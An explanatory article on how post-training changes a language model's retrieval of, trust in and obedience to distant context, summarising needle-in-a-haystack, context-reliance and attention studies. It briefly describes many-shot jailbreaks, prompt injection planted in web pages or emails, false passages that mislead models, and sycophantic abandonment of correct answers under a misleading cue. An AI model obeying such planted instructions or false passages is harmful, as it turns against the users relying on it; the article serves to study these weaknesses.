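# How post-training changes a language model's use of distant context, and what that means for jailbreaks

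## What does it mean for a language model to use distant context?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. Each new piece depends on the text before it, which is called the context. In a chat, the context usually starts with instructions from the company that runs the service, followed by every earlier message. It may also include documents or web pages that nobody has checked.

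Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat model, which answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. Some known ways to make those refusals fail rely on very long inputs, so it matters for safety whether post-training changes what a model does with material far back in its context.

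### Tokens, prediction and attention

A program first cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. The model then gives every possible next token a probability. To write, the system picks a token, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation. The post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that define the network) to make real text more probable. The usual measure of how probable a text is under the model is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, which is lower for likelier text. A response with a probability of 1 in 10 has an NLL of about 2.3, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has an NLL of about 4.6.

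The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces its growth from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million, enough for a 560,000-word novel in a single pass. But text can fit in the window without affecting the output. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 2024, trained for 128,000 tokens, made effective use of only about 64,000. The paper attributes this partly to limited training on distant tokens. In one large web corpus, cut into windows of 2,048 tokens, fewer than 20% of the token pairs available for training lay more than half a window apart.

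Earlier tokens affect the next one through attention. Most current models are transformers, networks with dozens of layers, and each attention layer has several "heads" that work in parallel. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, write out what a head computes. For the current position it forms a list of numbers, the query. Every position in the context has two lists of its own, a key and a value. The head multiplies the query with each key, entry by entry, adds up the products and rescales the total, which gives each position a score *s*. The softmax function then converts scores into weights:

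weight of token *i* = exp(*sᵢ*) ÷ the sum of exp(*sⱼ*) over all tokens *j* in the context

The weights add up to one, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. Distance can matter because the scores depend partly on position, and because every additional token adds a term to the sum in the denominator, which reduces the weights of all the others.

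### From base model to chat model

Lambert compares a base model with a post-trained one to show what post-training changes. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the base model, Llama 3.1 405B, outputs George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar. The post-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, outputs Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

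Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example instructions paired with good responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but only the response counts towards the loss, and the instruction serves only as context. Lambert puts the number of examples at roughly 10,000 for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and about a million for Tülu 3 two years later.

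Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole responses. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. The chat model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model's weights to raise the scores. A penalty that grows as the chat model's output probabilities move away from their starting values discourages large changes.

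Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. For each pair of responses, it measures how much training has changed the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss falls as the change for the preferred response increases relative to the change for the rejected one. Lambert notes that, as a side effect, both probabilities often fall, with the rejected response's falling further. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

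None of these methods is specifically about long inputs. Liu and colleagues observe that most techniques for choosing SFT examples select short ones, and that work on preference training also focused on short contexts until recently. A model can therefore be pretrained on long documents and then learn how to respond to users mostly from short exchanges. The effect on how it handles a 100,000-token prompt is not obvious in advance.

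Post-training also introduces the chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that marks where each message begins and ends and who it comes from. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) explains that, in one family of models, the base model takes plain text, while the markers let the chat model distinguish system prompts, user inputs and its own replies. The system message holds the operator's instructions. The attention formula is the same for these markers as for any other tokens, so any special authority the system message has comes from training. A document that a user pastes into a message sits between the same two markers as the user's own words.

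Because the template is only text, researchers can leave it out and compare three cases on the same task: the base model, the chat model with its template, and the chat model without it. Differences between the base model and the chat model without its template come from the changed weights, while those that appear only with the template come from the format. *As a Language Model* (2026), a study of how models refer to themselves, defends the method on these grounds and lists earlier work that used it.

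### Finding, trusting and obeying

"How far back does the model look?" can be a question about retrieval, about belief or about obedience, and a model may do well on one and badly on another. (The words are shorthand for patterns in output. Nobody needs to suppose that a model has beliefs in order to count its answers.)

Finding distant information is the easiest ability to test. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers insert one sentence, the needle, into a long stretch of unrelated text and ask the model to retrieve it, varying the length of the text and the depth of the needle. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, used it to compare eight open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters with their base versions. They scored the share of the needle's keywords that appeared in the first 100 tokens of the answer, averaged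 over 400 combinations of length and depth. They chose this test because it requires little skill at following instructions, which makes it fairer to base models. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, add a measure of unevenness called the recency gap, which is recall for facts in the last quarter of the context minus recall for those in the first quarter.

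Even a perfect score on a needle test is weak evidence that a model can find information in real documents, because a needle unrelated to the text around it is easy to spot and real documents contain many near-misses. Gollapudi and colleagues tested MSA-4B, a long-context model with a near-perfect score on a synthetic needle test, on picking the document that answers a search query. It chose correctly 93.8% of the time from 500 documents and 16.0% of the time from 10,000. An ordinary search index trained for this task reached only 20.2% on the larger collection, so much of the drop reflects a harder task rather than a weakness specific to language models.

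Measuring how much a model trusts a document requires a conflict between the document and what the model learned in training. For example, a document might say that the capital of Canada is Toronto, when the model has very probably learned "Ottawa". Researchers ask many questions about what such documents say, and the share of answers that follow the document is the model's context reliance. A model that answers "Ottawa" may have given its training more weight than the document, or it may have missed the sentence, so a careful experimenter first checks that the model can find the sentence when nothing contradicts it. High reliance is useful when a model summarizes a contract for a lawyer, but not when the document is a hoax.

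To test obedience, researchers place an instruction early, such as to answer in French or never to reveal a password, then add more text or turns of conversation and check whether the output still complies. *LaPA²* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test, in which a short piece of control text at the front of the context was meant to set the sentiment of what followed. In outputs of 256 tokens, 94% of first halves and 92% of second halves had the right sentiment. In outputs of 512 tokens, the figures were 92% and 75%. The models were mostly small and older, and the added text was their own output instead of a user's messages, so the results are weak evidence about a current chat model with a system prompt. They do illustrate the worry known as instruction drift, that a model will follow an early instruction less as the context grows.

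Obedience is also the ability for which more isn't clearly better. Operators want a chat model to keep following a system message from 50,000 tokens ago, but not to follow a command that a stranger has buried in the middle of a report.

### A worked case of dilution

A common explanation for fading is dilution, in which a fixed passage receives a smaller share of attention as the context grows. In the simplest case, a head spreads its attention evenly over every token. Yang and colleagues show that a passage's expected share is then its length divided by the total length. A 500-token instruction would get 50% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens, 5% in a context of 10,000, and 0.05% in a context of a million.

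Trained heads behave differently. Rizwan and colleagues cite a measurement by Qiu and colleagues of a 15-billion-parameter model that put 46.7% of its attention, averaged over all layers, on the first token, which normally carries no meaning. Softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one, so heads with nothing useful to pick out put their attention on that token, which researchers call an attention sink. The start and end of the context also tend to get more attention than the middle, whatever they contain. *FocuSFT* (2026), a paper on long-context training, uses "attention dilution" for the combined effect of these patterns, a broader sense than the shrinking share in the example.

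A head can learn to favour relevant tokens. If each token of the 500-token instruction has 19 times the weight of an ordinary token, the instruction still gets 50% of the attention at 10,000 tokens, because 500 × 19 equals the 9,500 tokens that compete with it. Each instruction token's score must then be about 2.9 higher than an ordinary token's, since the exponential of 2.9 is roughly 19. Mohsin and colleagues show that for a single relevant token to hold a fixed share of attention, its lead in score must grow with the logarithm of the context's length. If the lead stays constant, the token's share falls as the context grows. The required lead rises slowly. For half the attention, the token needs a lead of about 9 in a context of 10,000 tokens and about 14 in a context of a million.

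Gollapudi and colleagues trained a retrieval model with 0.6 billion parameters and found that, as they enlarged the collection of documents, the correct document's share of one middle layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Some individual heads still ranked the correct document first more often than the model named it in its answer, so some of the information was present but did not reach the output. When the researchers rescaled the attention scores to account for length and limited how many documents competed for attention, accuracy at around a million tokens rose from 0.2% to 20.0%. This is good evidence that dilution hurt this model's accuracy, though the model was working at lengths far beyond those it was trained on.

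The uniform figures of 50% and 5% are therefore a reference point rather than a prediction. Some newer designs depart further from them. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Kimi K3, an open model with a million-token window, uses softmax attention in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 keep a fixed-size running summary in which older material fades at a learned rate. A share of attention also does not translate directly into behaviour. In the very small models that Rizwan and colleagues trained, the strength of the sink and the unevenness of recall varied independently.

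### Where the risk comes in

Models can also pick up a task from examples in the context. If the context contains a few English words with their French translations, followed by another English word, the model will usually supply the French. This is called in-context learning. The examples, known as "shots", change the model's behaviour but not its weights. Base models do this without post-training, and long context windows have room for hundreds of shots.

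A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to do something its post-training taught it to refuse. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who fills the context with examples of the forbidden behaviour so that the model picks it up through in-context learning. In a prompt injection, the attacker targets another user by planting an instruction in material that user will ask the model to process, such as a web page or an email. The user may never see the instruction. For both jailbreaks and prompt injections, researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants.

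The first question is whether post-training changes how well a model finds distant material, how much it relies on that material, or how readily it follows instructions in it. The second is whether any such change makes these attacks, or the fading of early instructions, more or less dangerous. The two questions need separate evidence, because a chat model could be worse than its base model at finding a fact 30,000 tokens back and be no easier to attack as a result. Also, if an attack becomes more effective as it gets longer, the cause could be entirely in-context learning, which the model was capable of before post-training.

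## Can a chat model find distant information as well as its base model?

Post-training seems to leave most of a model's ability to find distant information intact, but the chat template makes some of it harder to use. The best evidence is the needle test that Wang and colleagues ran on eight open base models and their chat versions. They placed the needle at 20 depths in contexts of 20 lengths, from 200 tokens up to each model's maximum, which ranged from about 4,000 to 32,000. They also removed the line breaks around the needle to make it harder to spot.

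The base models received plain text, and the chat models received the same prompts with and without their templates. In the main comparison, the researchers also supplied the opening words of the answer, so the model only had to complete the sentence. The table gives recall (the share of keywords found).

| Model | Base model | Chat model, no template | Chat model, with template | Chat model, with template, answer not started |
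|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 92.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 98.9% | 96.1% | 91.5% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.6% | 99.9% | 96.1% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9% | 98.2% | 95.6% | 94.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 100% | 99.0% | 94.1% | 93.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 100% | 99.3% | 84.7% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

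The chat model with its template did worse than its base model in six of the eight pairs, by between 0.4 points (Gemma 2 27B) and 15 points (Mistral 7B v0.3). Removing the template raised recall in all eight chat models, though for Llama 2 7B the change was smaller than the variation between prompt wordings. Llama 3.1 8B is an outlier because its base model did unusually badly. Across the other seven pairs, average recall was 99.6% for the base models, 94.8% for the chat models with their templates and 98.9% for the chat models without them. So about four of the five points lost depend on the format of the prompt.

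Wang and colleagues therefore describe the ability as masked rather than lost. If post-training had overwritten whatever finds and copies a distant sentence, deleting a few marker tokens could not restore recall. The distinction matters less to users, because chat services normally apply the template to every message.

Most scores are close to 100%, so the test could miss a modest loss on harder material. The needle also doesn't contradict anything the model learned earlier, so the test does not capture the fall in context reliance that *Context-Parametric Inversion* reports during instruction tuning. The low scores in the last column may be partly due to wordy answers, since only keywords near the start of the output count. Companies do not release the base versions of their strongest commercial models, so the test could not include them.

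### A shift of attention between roles

The template labels the long document as user text and the opening words of the answer as assistant text. Wang and colleagues suspected that chat models learn to give less weight to user text. They measured how one attention head in a middle layer distributed its attention as the model produced the first new word of its answer. In every model, adding the template lowered the share of attention on user tokens and raised the share on assistant tokens.

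The shift also appeared in Llama 3 and Gemma 2, which found the needle every time at the lengths used for this measurement, so a drop in attention does not necessarily cause a miss. The choice of head may also exaggerate the effect. The researchers picked the head that attended most to user tokens without the template, and a head chosen for an extreme value in one condition tends to look less extreme in another.

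A more direct test is to change the attention and see whether recall improves. The researchers multiplied the attention on all non-user tokens by a factor below one, then rescaled the weights to add up to one. For example, if user tokens receive 60% of a head's attention and the factor is 0.5, the other tokens' share shrinks from 40% to 20%, and rescaling raises the user tokens' share to 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 75%.

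They applied this steering to one head per layer in the two Llama 2 chat models. In the 13B model, recall with the template rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, compared with 95.8% without the template, so steering closed a little under half of the gap. The 7B model already scored 99.2% and had almost no room to improve. The researchers chose the best of six factors on the same test, which inflates the result. Scores fell slightly on DROP, a reading test that requires counting, sorting or arithmetic. The experiment supports the idea that misdirected attention is part of the cause, but only in one model and with a small effect.

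### Does post-training favour the start of the context?

An average over 20 depths can hide a weak spot. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for one using 2,655 real Google queries. They gave each model a question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Most models did best when the answer passage came first or last and worst when it was somewhere in the middle.

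The researchers tested whether instruction tuning caused the U-shaped pattern. Training examples usually put the instruction at the beginning, which might teach a model to give the start of its context more weight. They compared MPT-30B, an open base model, with its instruction-tuned version, and both showed the same pattern. The accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was nearly 10 points for the base model and around 4 for the tuned one, and the tuned model was more accurate at every position.

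This result doesn't necessarily contradict the needle results, in which chat models usually did worse, because the tasks reward different skills. Completing a sentence from the context requires little instruction-following, while answering a question from many similar passages is close to what instruction tuning teaches. The tuned model's higher accuracy may therefore have little to do with retrieval. Its smaller gap between positions is better evidence of better retrieval, because a general improvement at answering questions should help at every position.

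These results do not fit well with the idea that tuning makes models favour the start of the context. With 20 passages, the tuned MPT model answered 53.7% of questions correctly when the right passage came first and 56.3% when it came last. With 30 passages the figures were 51.6% and 54.1%, and with 10 they were almost equal. In Llama 2, the 7B base and chat models both favoured the end. If post-training had taught models to favour the start, the 7B chat model should have shown some sign of it. Post-training roughly halved the 13B model's accuracy gap between positions, from 20 points to 10, and barely changed the 70B model's pattern. Model size made more difference than post-training to how position affected accuracy.

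*Stress-Testing Long-Context Language Models with Lifelong ICL and Task Haystack* (Xu, Ye and Ren, 2024) used a harder test and also found a preference for recent material. The test filled the context with a series of classification tasks, such as detecting clickbait or puns, each with an instruction and a few labelled examples. The model then had to give a new answer for one of those tasks. It passed if it did not do significantly worse than when that task's examples were the only ones in the prompt. All the models had near-perfect scores on the ordinary needle test, but at 32,000 tokens most of the open ones passed less than 60% of the time.

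FILM-7B, which was trained on synthetic questions about material in its context, was one of the weaker performers. In prompts longer than 12,000 tokens, it had particular trouble when the relevant examples were in the first three-quarters of the prompt. Repeating the examples just before the final question raised its accuracy by 2.9 points and Mistral 7B's by 1.6. Deleting the examples lowered FILM-7B's accuracy by 4.1 points and Mistral 7B's by 3.3. So both models used distant examples to some extent, but less than nearby ones.

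Pass rates on this test are hard to compare between base and chat models, because each model is measured against its own performance on a short prompt. If a model learns little from examples even in a short prompt, its accuracy can't fall much when they are far away. A version of Llama 2 7B with an 80,000-token window and no instruction tuning or RLHF passed 76.3% of the time at the longest setting, against 47.5% for Mistral 7B. But with only the relevant examples in the prompt, the Llama model's accuracy was 59.8%, against Mistral's 80.3%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the missing post-training may explain this pattern, and recommend reading pass rates alongside accuracy.

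### The same retrieval heads, before and after

If chat models keep the ability to find distant text, the parts of the network that find it should survive post-training. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified a small set of attention heads that copy text from the context into the answer. They ran about 600 needle tests on each model. When the model wrote a token from the needle, a head counted as copying it if the head's largest attention weight fell on that same token inside the needle. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copied, so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

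Only about 3% to 6% of heads had an average score above 0.1, the threshold for counting as a retrieval head. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, pushed needle scores below 50 out of 100 in every model tested this way, while disabling 50 random heads lowered them much less. The retrieval heads therefore probably cause successful recall rather than just accompany it.

Wu and colleagues then compared Mistral 7B v0.2 and Qwen1.5 14B with their chat versions. The heads' scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its chat version, and below 0.1 between models from different families. Largely the same heads did the copying before and after post-training.

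Mistral 7B v0.2 was also one of the eight pairs in the needle test described above. Its chat version kept 99.0% recall in plain text but dropped to 94.1% with the template, so a model can keep its retrieval heads but use them less reliably. The heads may fail by attending to the wrong place. When a model made up an answer instead of finding the needle, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the attention sink at the start of the context.

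Many of these heads seem to form early. In models of 0.6 billion parameters, *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) found an average of four retrieval heads at the end of pretraining and seven after a further round of pretraining, including all of the original heads.

Post-training can still change how much influence a head has. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined two groups of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, one earlier and one later, that retrieve a stated opinion or an answer. The base and instruction-tuned models shared seven of their ten strongest heads in the earlier group and nine of ten in the later group. But the tuned model's ten strongest heads in the earlier group had, on average, more than twice the effect they had in the base model.

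In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) followed a similar mechanism through successive stages of post-training in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model). The prompts were multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a user suggesting the wrong answer. Much of the cue's effect passed through a small group of attention heads that the base models already had. Copying the base model's query and output weights for these heads into a tuned model barely changed how often the tuned model abandoned a correct answer.

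The final reinforcement learning stage nevertheless strengthened the cue's effect in 12 of 13 comparisons with the preceding DPO checkpoint. To find out why, the researchers swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the two checkpoints, keeping each model's own weights for everything else. When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap moved each checkpoint's behaviour 61% to 73% of the way towards the other's in both Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. So reinforcement learning can make a model respond more strongly to a cue in its context mainly by changing attention in layers before the heads responsible for that response.

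The experiment used short prompts, so it did not directly test the effect of distance. It does make a masking effect in long prompts more plausible, because it shows that post-training can change how a model uses its existing heads without replacing them. Gupta and colleagues also found that four of six base models could barely answer correctly in chat format, which is a reason to test base models in plain text, as the needle comparison did.

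### Does it matter that post-training examples are short?

A model uses the same matrices to compute queries and keys at every position in the context. Training it on conversations of 1,500 tokens therefore also changes how it compares tokens 100,000 positions apart, but no training example is long enough to test the effect. The change could be harmless, helpful or damaging.

Post-training does not always require long examples, judging by two older models. Alibaba's Qwen team used only short instructions in the reinforcement learning stage for Qwen2.5 (2024), and Meta's Llama 2 Long (2023) improved on long inputs after tuning on short instructions alone.

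The content of the training examples may matter more than their length. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama 2 7B base model on different public datasets and tested each resulting model with its chat template, without supplying the start of its answer. Recall was 34% after training on ShareGPT, whose conversations average 1,568 tokens, and 98.5% after training on UltraChat, whose conversations average 1,437. Both tests used contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, so conversation length cannot explain the difference.

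In the final version of their paper, Wang and colleagues trace the problem to training examples in which the response hardly depends on what the user wrote. For example, a model that can already answer a question about French history can predict the response well without paying much attention to an accompanying passage. After many such examples, it may learn that it can often ignore user text.

To find the examples that do depend on the user's text, the researchers measured the share of the response tokens' attention that went to it, using the head in a middle layer where that share was highest. Only 10% of instructions in ShareGPT and 18% in UltraChat met a cut-off of 60%, compared with 23% in WizardLM, a third dataset with much shorter conversations. The researchers added a special token to these instructions during training, then added the same token to every test prompt. Recall rose from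 34% to 70% for the model trained on ShareGPT and from 74% to 93% for the one trained on WizardLM, which they tested only up to 1,000 tokens. For the UltraChat model, it fell from 98.5% to 97.3%.

The gains suggest that a model can learn when to rely more on its context. They do not prove that the share of context-dependent examples caused the original losses, since the model trained on WizardLM, which had the highest share, still had only 74% recall. The gains also came with a drop in the ShareGPT model's score on a general chat test, from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10.

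Training on reasoning can do more serious damage to a model's ability to find distant information. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, tested the same models immediately before and after SFT. The models were hybrids, which use softmax attention in only some of their layers, as Kimi K3 does. One round of training used ordinary instructions from the Tülu 3 dataset, and another used chain-of-thought examples that solve mathematics problems step by step. The table shows accuracy on one of the harder needle tests for HypeNet-9B, the largest model.

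| HypeNet-9B | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 53.0% | 95.0% | 83.8% | 52.0% |
| After instruction SFT | 96.2% | 96.8% | 95.8% | 86.8% |
| After chain-of-thought SFT | 98.2% | 90.0% | 47.8% | 22.8% |

Ordinary instruction tuning improved recall at every length. Chain-of-thought training improved recall at 32,000 tokens but more than halved it at 256,000, so a test limited to shorter contexts would have made the training look beneficial. On another needle test, accuracy at 256,000 tokens fell from 67.2% to 9.4%. Accuracy on an easier test stayed at 100% throughout.

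Zhou and colleagues blame the structure of reasoning examples, in which each step depends mostly on the steps just before it. They model this as a Markov process, meaning that the next state of the reasoning depends only on the current one. Under that assumption, and some technical ones, they prove a limit on the training signal for the attention score between two tokens:

average signal at distance *d* ≤ *C* × exp(−*d* ÷ *W*)

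Here *C* is a constant and *W* is a length, in tokens, that depends on how quickly the reasoning process forgets its earlier states. At a distance of five times *W*, the limit is less than 1% of its value at distance zero. Training therefore adjusts queries and keys to suit nearby tokens, and any effect on distant ones is a side effect. The values, which determine what a head copies once it attends to the right place, still receive a useful training signal.

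The theory is probably incomplete, because signals also weaken with distance during pretraining, yet models evidently still learn long-range recall. The damage also varied. After training on a second chain-of-thought dataset, HypeNet-9B again lost recall at 256,000 tokens, but the 5B version improved from 75.2% to 91.4% on the test shown in the table. Hybrids may be especially vulnerable because they depend on a few softmax layers for distant recall, and the experiments did not include ordinary transformers.

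If the damage lies in the queries and keys, restoring those matrices from before SFT should bring back some of the lost recall, even with every other weight unchanged. In HypeNet-9B, this raised accuracy at 256,000 tokens from 22.8% to 42.6%, while accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell only from 39.8% to 37.6%. In the 2B model, on the other needle test at 64,000 tokens, restoring the queries and keys raised accuracy from 81.8% to 91.2%, while restoring the values instead lowered it to 57.2%.

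## Does post-training make a model trust its context more or less?

Post-training can make a model rely on its context more or less, depending on the training examples. In most direct comparisons, chat models follow a bare false statement in the prompt less often than their base models do, but a detailed false passage misleads both. The experiments mostly use short prompts, so they measure how much a model relies on a claim but not how that reliance changes with distance.

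### Context reliance rises, then falls

*Context-Parametric Inversion*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University, tracked context reliance throughout SFT. The researchers fine-tuned three base models (Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B) on three public instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca), for up to two passes through the data.

They built or adapted three tests in which the prompt contradicts something the model probably knows. One swaps names and achievements in the biographies of 500 real people. Another asks 400 questions about invented world events and varies where in the passage the answer appears. The third asks for a wrong ending to a famous quotation, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow".

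In Llama 2 7B trained on TULU, context reliance rose from about 30% to 60% early in training, then fell to about 35%. On the invented world events alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. The model's average score on four standard benchmarks, covering mathematics, factual knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, kept improving, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the decline. Ordinary overfitting is also unlikely, because the peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the training data. The same rise and fall appeared across the models and datasets, and it persisted when the prompt included an instruction to prefer the context.

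Further training undid most of Llama 2's early gain in reliance on context, but the final 35% is still slightly above the base model's 30%. The base model's figure may be too low, because the researchers put the test questions into each dataset's instruction template, a format that was new to that model.

### How training can reward ignoring the context

The researchers explain this much as Wang and colleagues explained missed needles: a model can answer some training examples without their context. It needs the passage to answer which instrument someone called Emmy played, but if the question is about Einstein, it can answer from memory. The researchers call the Emmy example "context-critical".

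They analyse the effect in a very small transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its prompts have three tokens, a context, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". The score of a possible answer *a* is:

score of *a* = *w*₁ × *v*₁(*a*) + *w*₂ × *v*₂(*a*) + *w*₃ × *v*₃(*a*)

The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are the shares of attention on the context, subject and relation. Each *v*(*a*) measures how strongly the corresponding token's value favours *a*. For "Thailand", this reflects the model's stored knowledge of the country.

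An example changes the weights more when the model does badly on it. The change is roughly proportional to one minus the probability of the right answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the model starts with a 10% chance of answering correctly about Emmy and an 80% chance about Einstein. The Emmy example then has a much larger effect than the Einstein example (0.9 compared with 0.2), and it moves attention towards the context.

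After some training, the probabilities might be 95% and 85%, which gives strengths of 0.05 and 0.15, so Einstein's example now dominates. In that example, the model's memory supports the right answer even more strongly than the passage does, so moving attention from the context back to the subject can reduce the loss. In a later test with the prompt "Chiang Mai, Thailand, capital", more attention on "Thailand" makes Bangkok more likely, and the model ignores the context.

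The researchers prove that, for a suitable learning rate, the first training step raises attention to the context and the second lowers it. The proof assumes that at least half of the examples are context-critical and that training changes only the queries and keys. Two related results suggest that ordinary training makes the reversal stronger. Training on questions with no passage shifts attention further towards the subject. When training can also change the values, the model starts to memorize the answers to context-critical examples, so it needs the context less to answer them.

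A proof about two training steps in a one-layer network shows that the mechanism is possible, but it doesn't establish that the mechanism operates in Llama. When Llama 2 7B was trained on Alpaca, its average attention to the context rose and then fell. The researchers draw no causal conclusion from this, because information from the context spreads to other tokens as it passes through the layers.

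### Controls and attempted fixes

The better evidence comes from changing the training data. One simple alternative explanation is that SFT teaches the model more facts, which then compete with the false ones in the tests. About 5% of Alpaca's examples mention countries or their capitals. A model trained without these examples still relied on context more at first and then less when tested on passages that give a country the wrong capital.

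Training only on the Alpaca examples that come with context, about 30% of the dataset, produced the same pattern. So did training on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which every passage contains the answer word for word. A shortage of examples with context therefore seems unlikely to be the cause.

The drop almost disappeared only when the researchers removed examples that the model could answer without the passage. They measured how well the model predicted each response with the context left out, then deleted the quarter of examples with the most predictable responses. Context reliance barely fell with the filtered Alpaca data and did not fall with the filtered SQuAD data. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the filter removes the examples that are supposed to cause the drop. Filtering also lowered scores on the standard benchmarks. Many instruction datasets don't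 separate the passage from the question, so developers could not easily filter them the same way.

Two other fixes had limited success:

- **Adding examples with false passages.** When these made up an extra 10% of Alpaca, context reliance improved on the altered biographies, which resemble the added data, but not on the quotations. Accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. An extra 1% in TULU made little difference to either problem.
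- **Training only the queries and keys.** This leaves the model less room to memorize new facts. It helped on the invented world events but not on the biographies or quotations, and it can lower scores on standard benchmarks.

Preference training may work better. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained nine versions of a model from one starting checkpoint. DPO brought context-following close to its maximum on data like the training data, while SFT on conflicting facts gave a moderate gain. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to the same prompt against each other, gave only a small gain. The DPO result does not show whether the improvement carries over to other kinds of conflict, where the extra Alpaca data failed.

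### Instruction tuning with and without supplied passages

If the data matter this much, two chat models built from the same base model could differ widely. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* by training two versions each of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on about 29,000 instructions. One version's training data included relevant passages next to the sentences they supported, while the other's contained only the instructions and responses. The table gives accuracy on questions whose passages contradict well-known facts, and the average over all 11 question-answering tests. The models were given passages in every test.

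| Model | False passages, trained without context | False passages, trained with context | All tests, trained without context | All tests, trained with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1% | 75.1% | 52.9 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 72.3% | 57.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 71.0% | 60.2 | 66.5 |

Training with passages raised context reliance by 12 to 21 points, but it didn't help on every test. For example, Llama 2's accuracy on one set of factual questions fell from 69.8% to 60.2%.

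The version of Llama 3.1 trained with passages also gave its highest attention to the supplied passage for 60.6% of the tokens it generated, compared with 23.6% for the other version, which more often attended to its own earlier output. Both versions were fine-tuned, so this difference comes from the fine-tuning examples, unlike the shift that Wang and colleagues produced by adding a chat template.

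When the researchers removed the passages at test time, the models trained with passages did worse than the others, because they had to answer from memory. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained models on false facts. The models trained without passages memorized the false facts more strongly and forgot more of what they already knew. This fits the idea that a model stores less in its weights when the context already supplies the answer.

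These results are consistent with the rise and fall during SFT because they compare only finished models. Reliance could have peaked and declined in both versions and still ended higher in the one trained with passages. Among single models trained on a mixture, one with about half its examples in each form gave the best balance. Sending each prompt to one of two separately trained models, depending on whether the prompt included a passage, worked even better.

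### Base and chat models given the same false claims

Commercial post-training is much longer and more varied than the training in these experiments, so released models are worth testing too. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tested three small base models and their chat versions on identical plain-text prompts. Some prompts stated a false claim in one sentence, such as that the capital of Russia is Tokyo, then repeated the start of that sentence for the model to finish. Others surrounded the claim with invented evidence, such as a listing on an official government website. The table shows how often each model followed the false claim.

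| Model | Base, one sentence | Chat, one sentence | Base, full passage | Chat, full passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Post-training lowered reliance on the single sentence by 41 to 50 points. With the longer passage, the difference was at most 12 points, and every model followed the false claim in the great majority of cases. Post-training would therefore hinder someone planting false information in a document mainly if the claim were short and unsupported. The same effect could make a chat model reject a correct update that a document states briefly.

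The base models' scores may exaggerate their trust in the context, because a base model can complete a repeated sentence just by copying it. The longer passages repeat the false answer several times, so copying could inflate those scores too.

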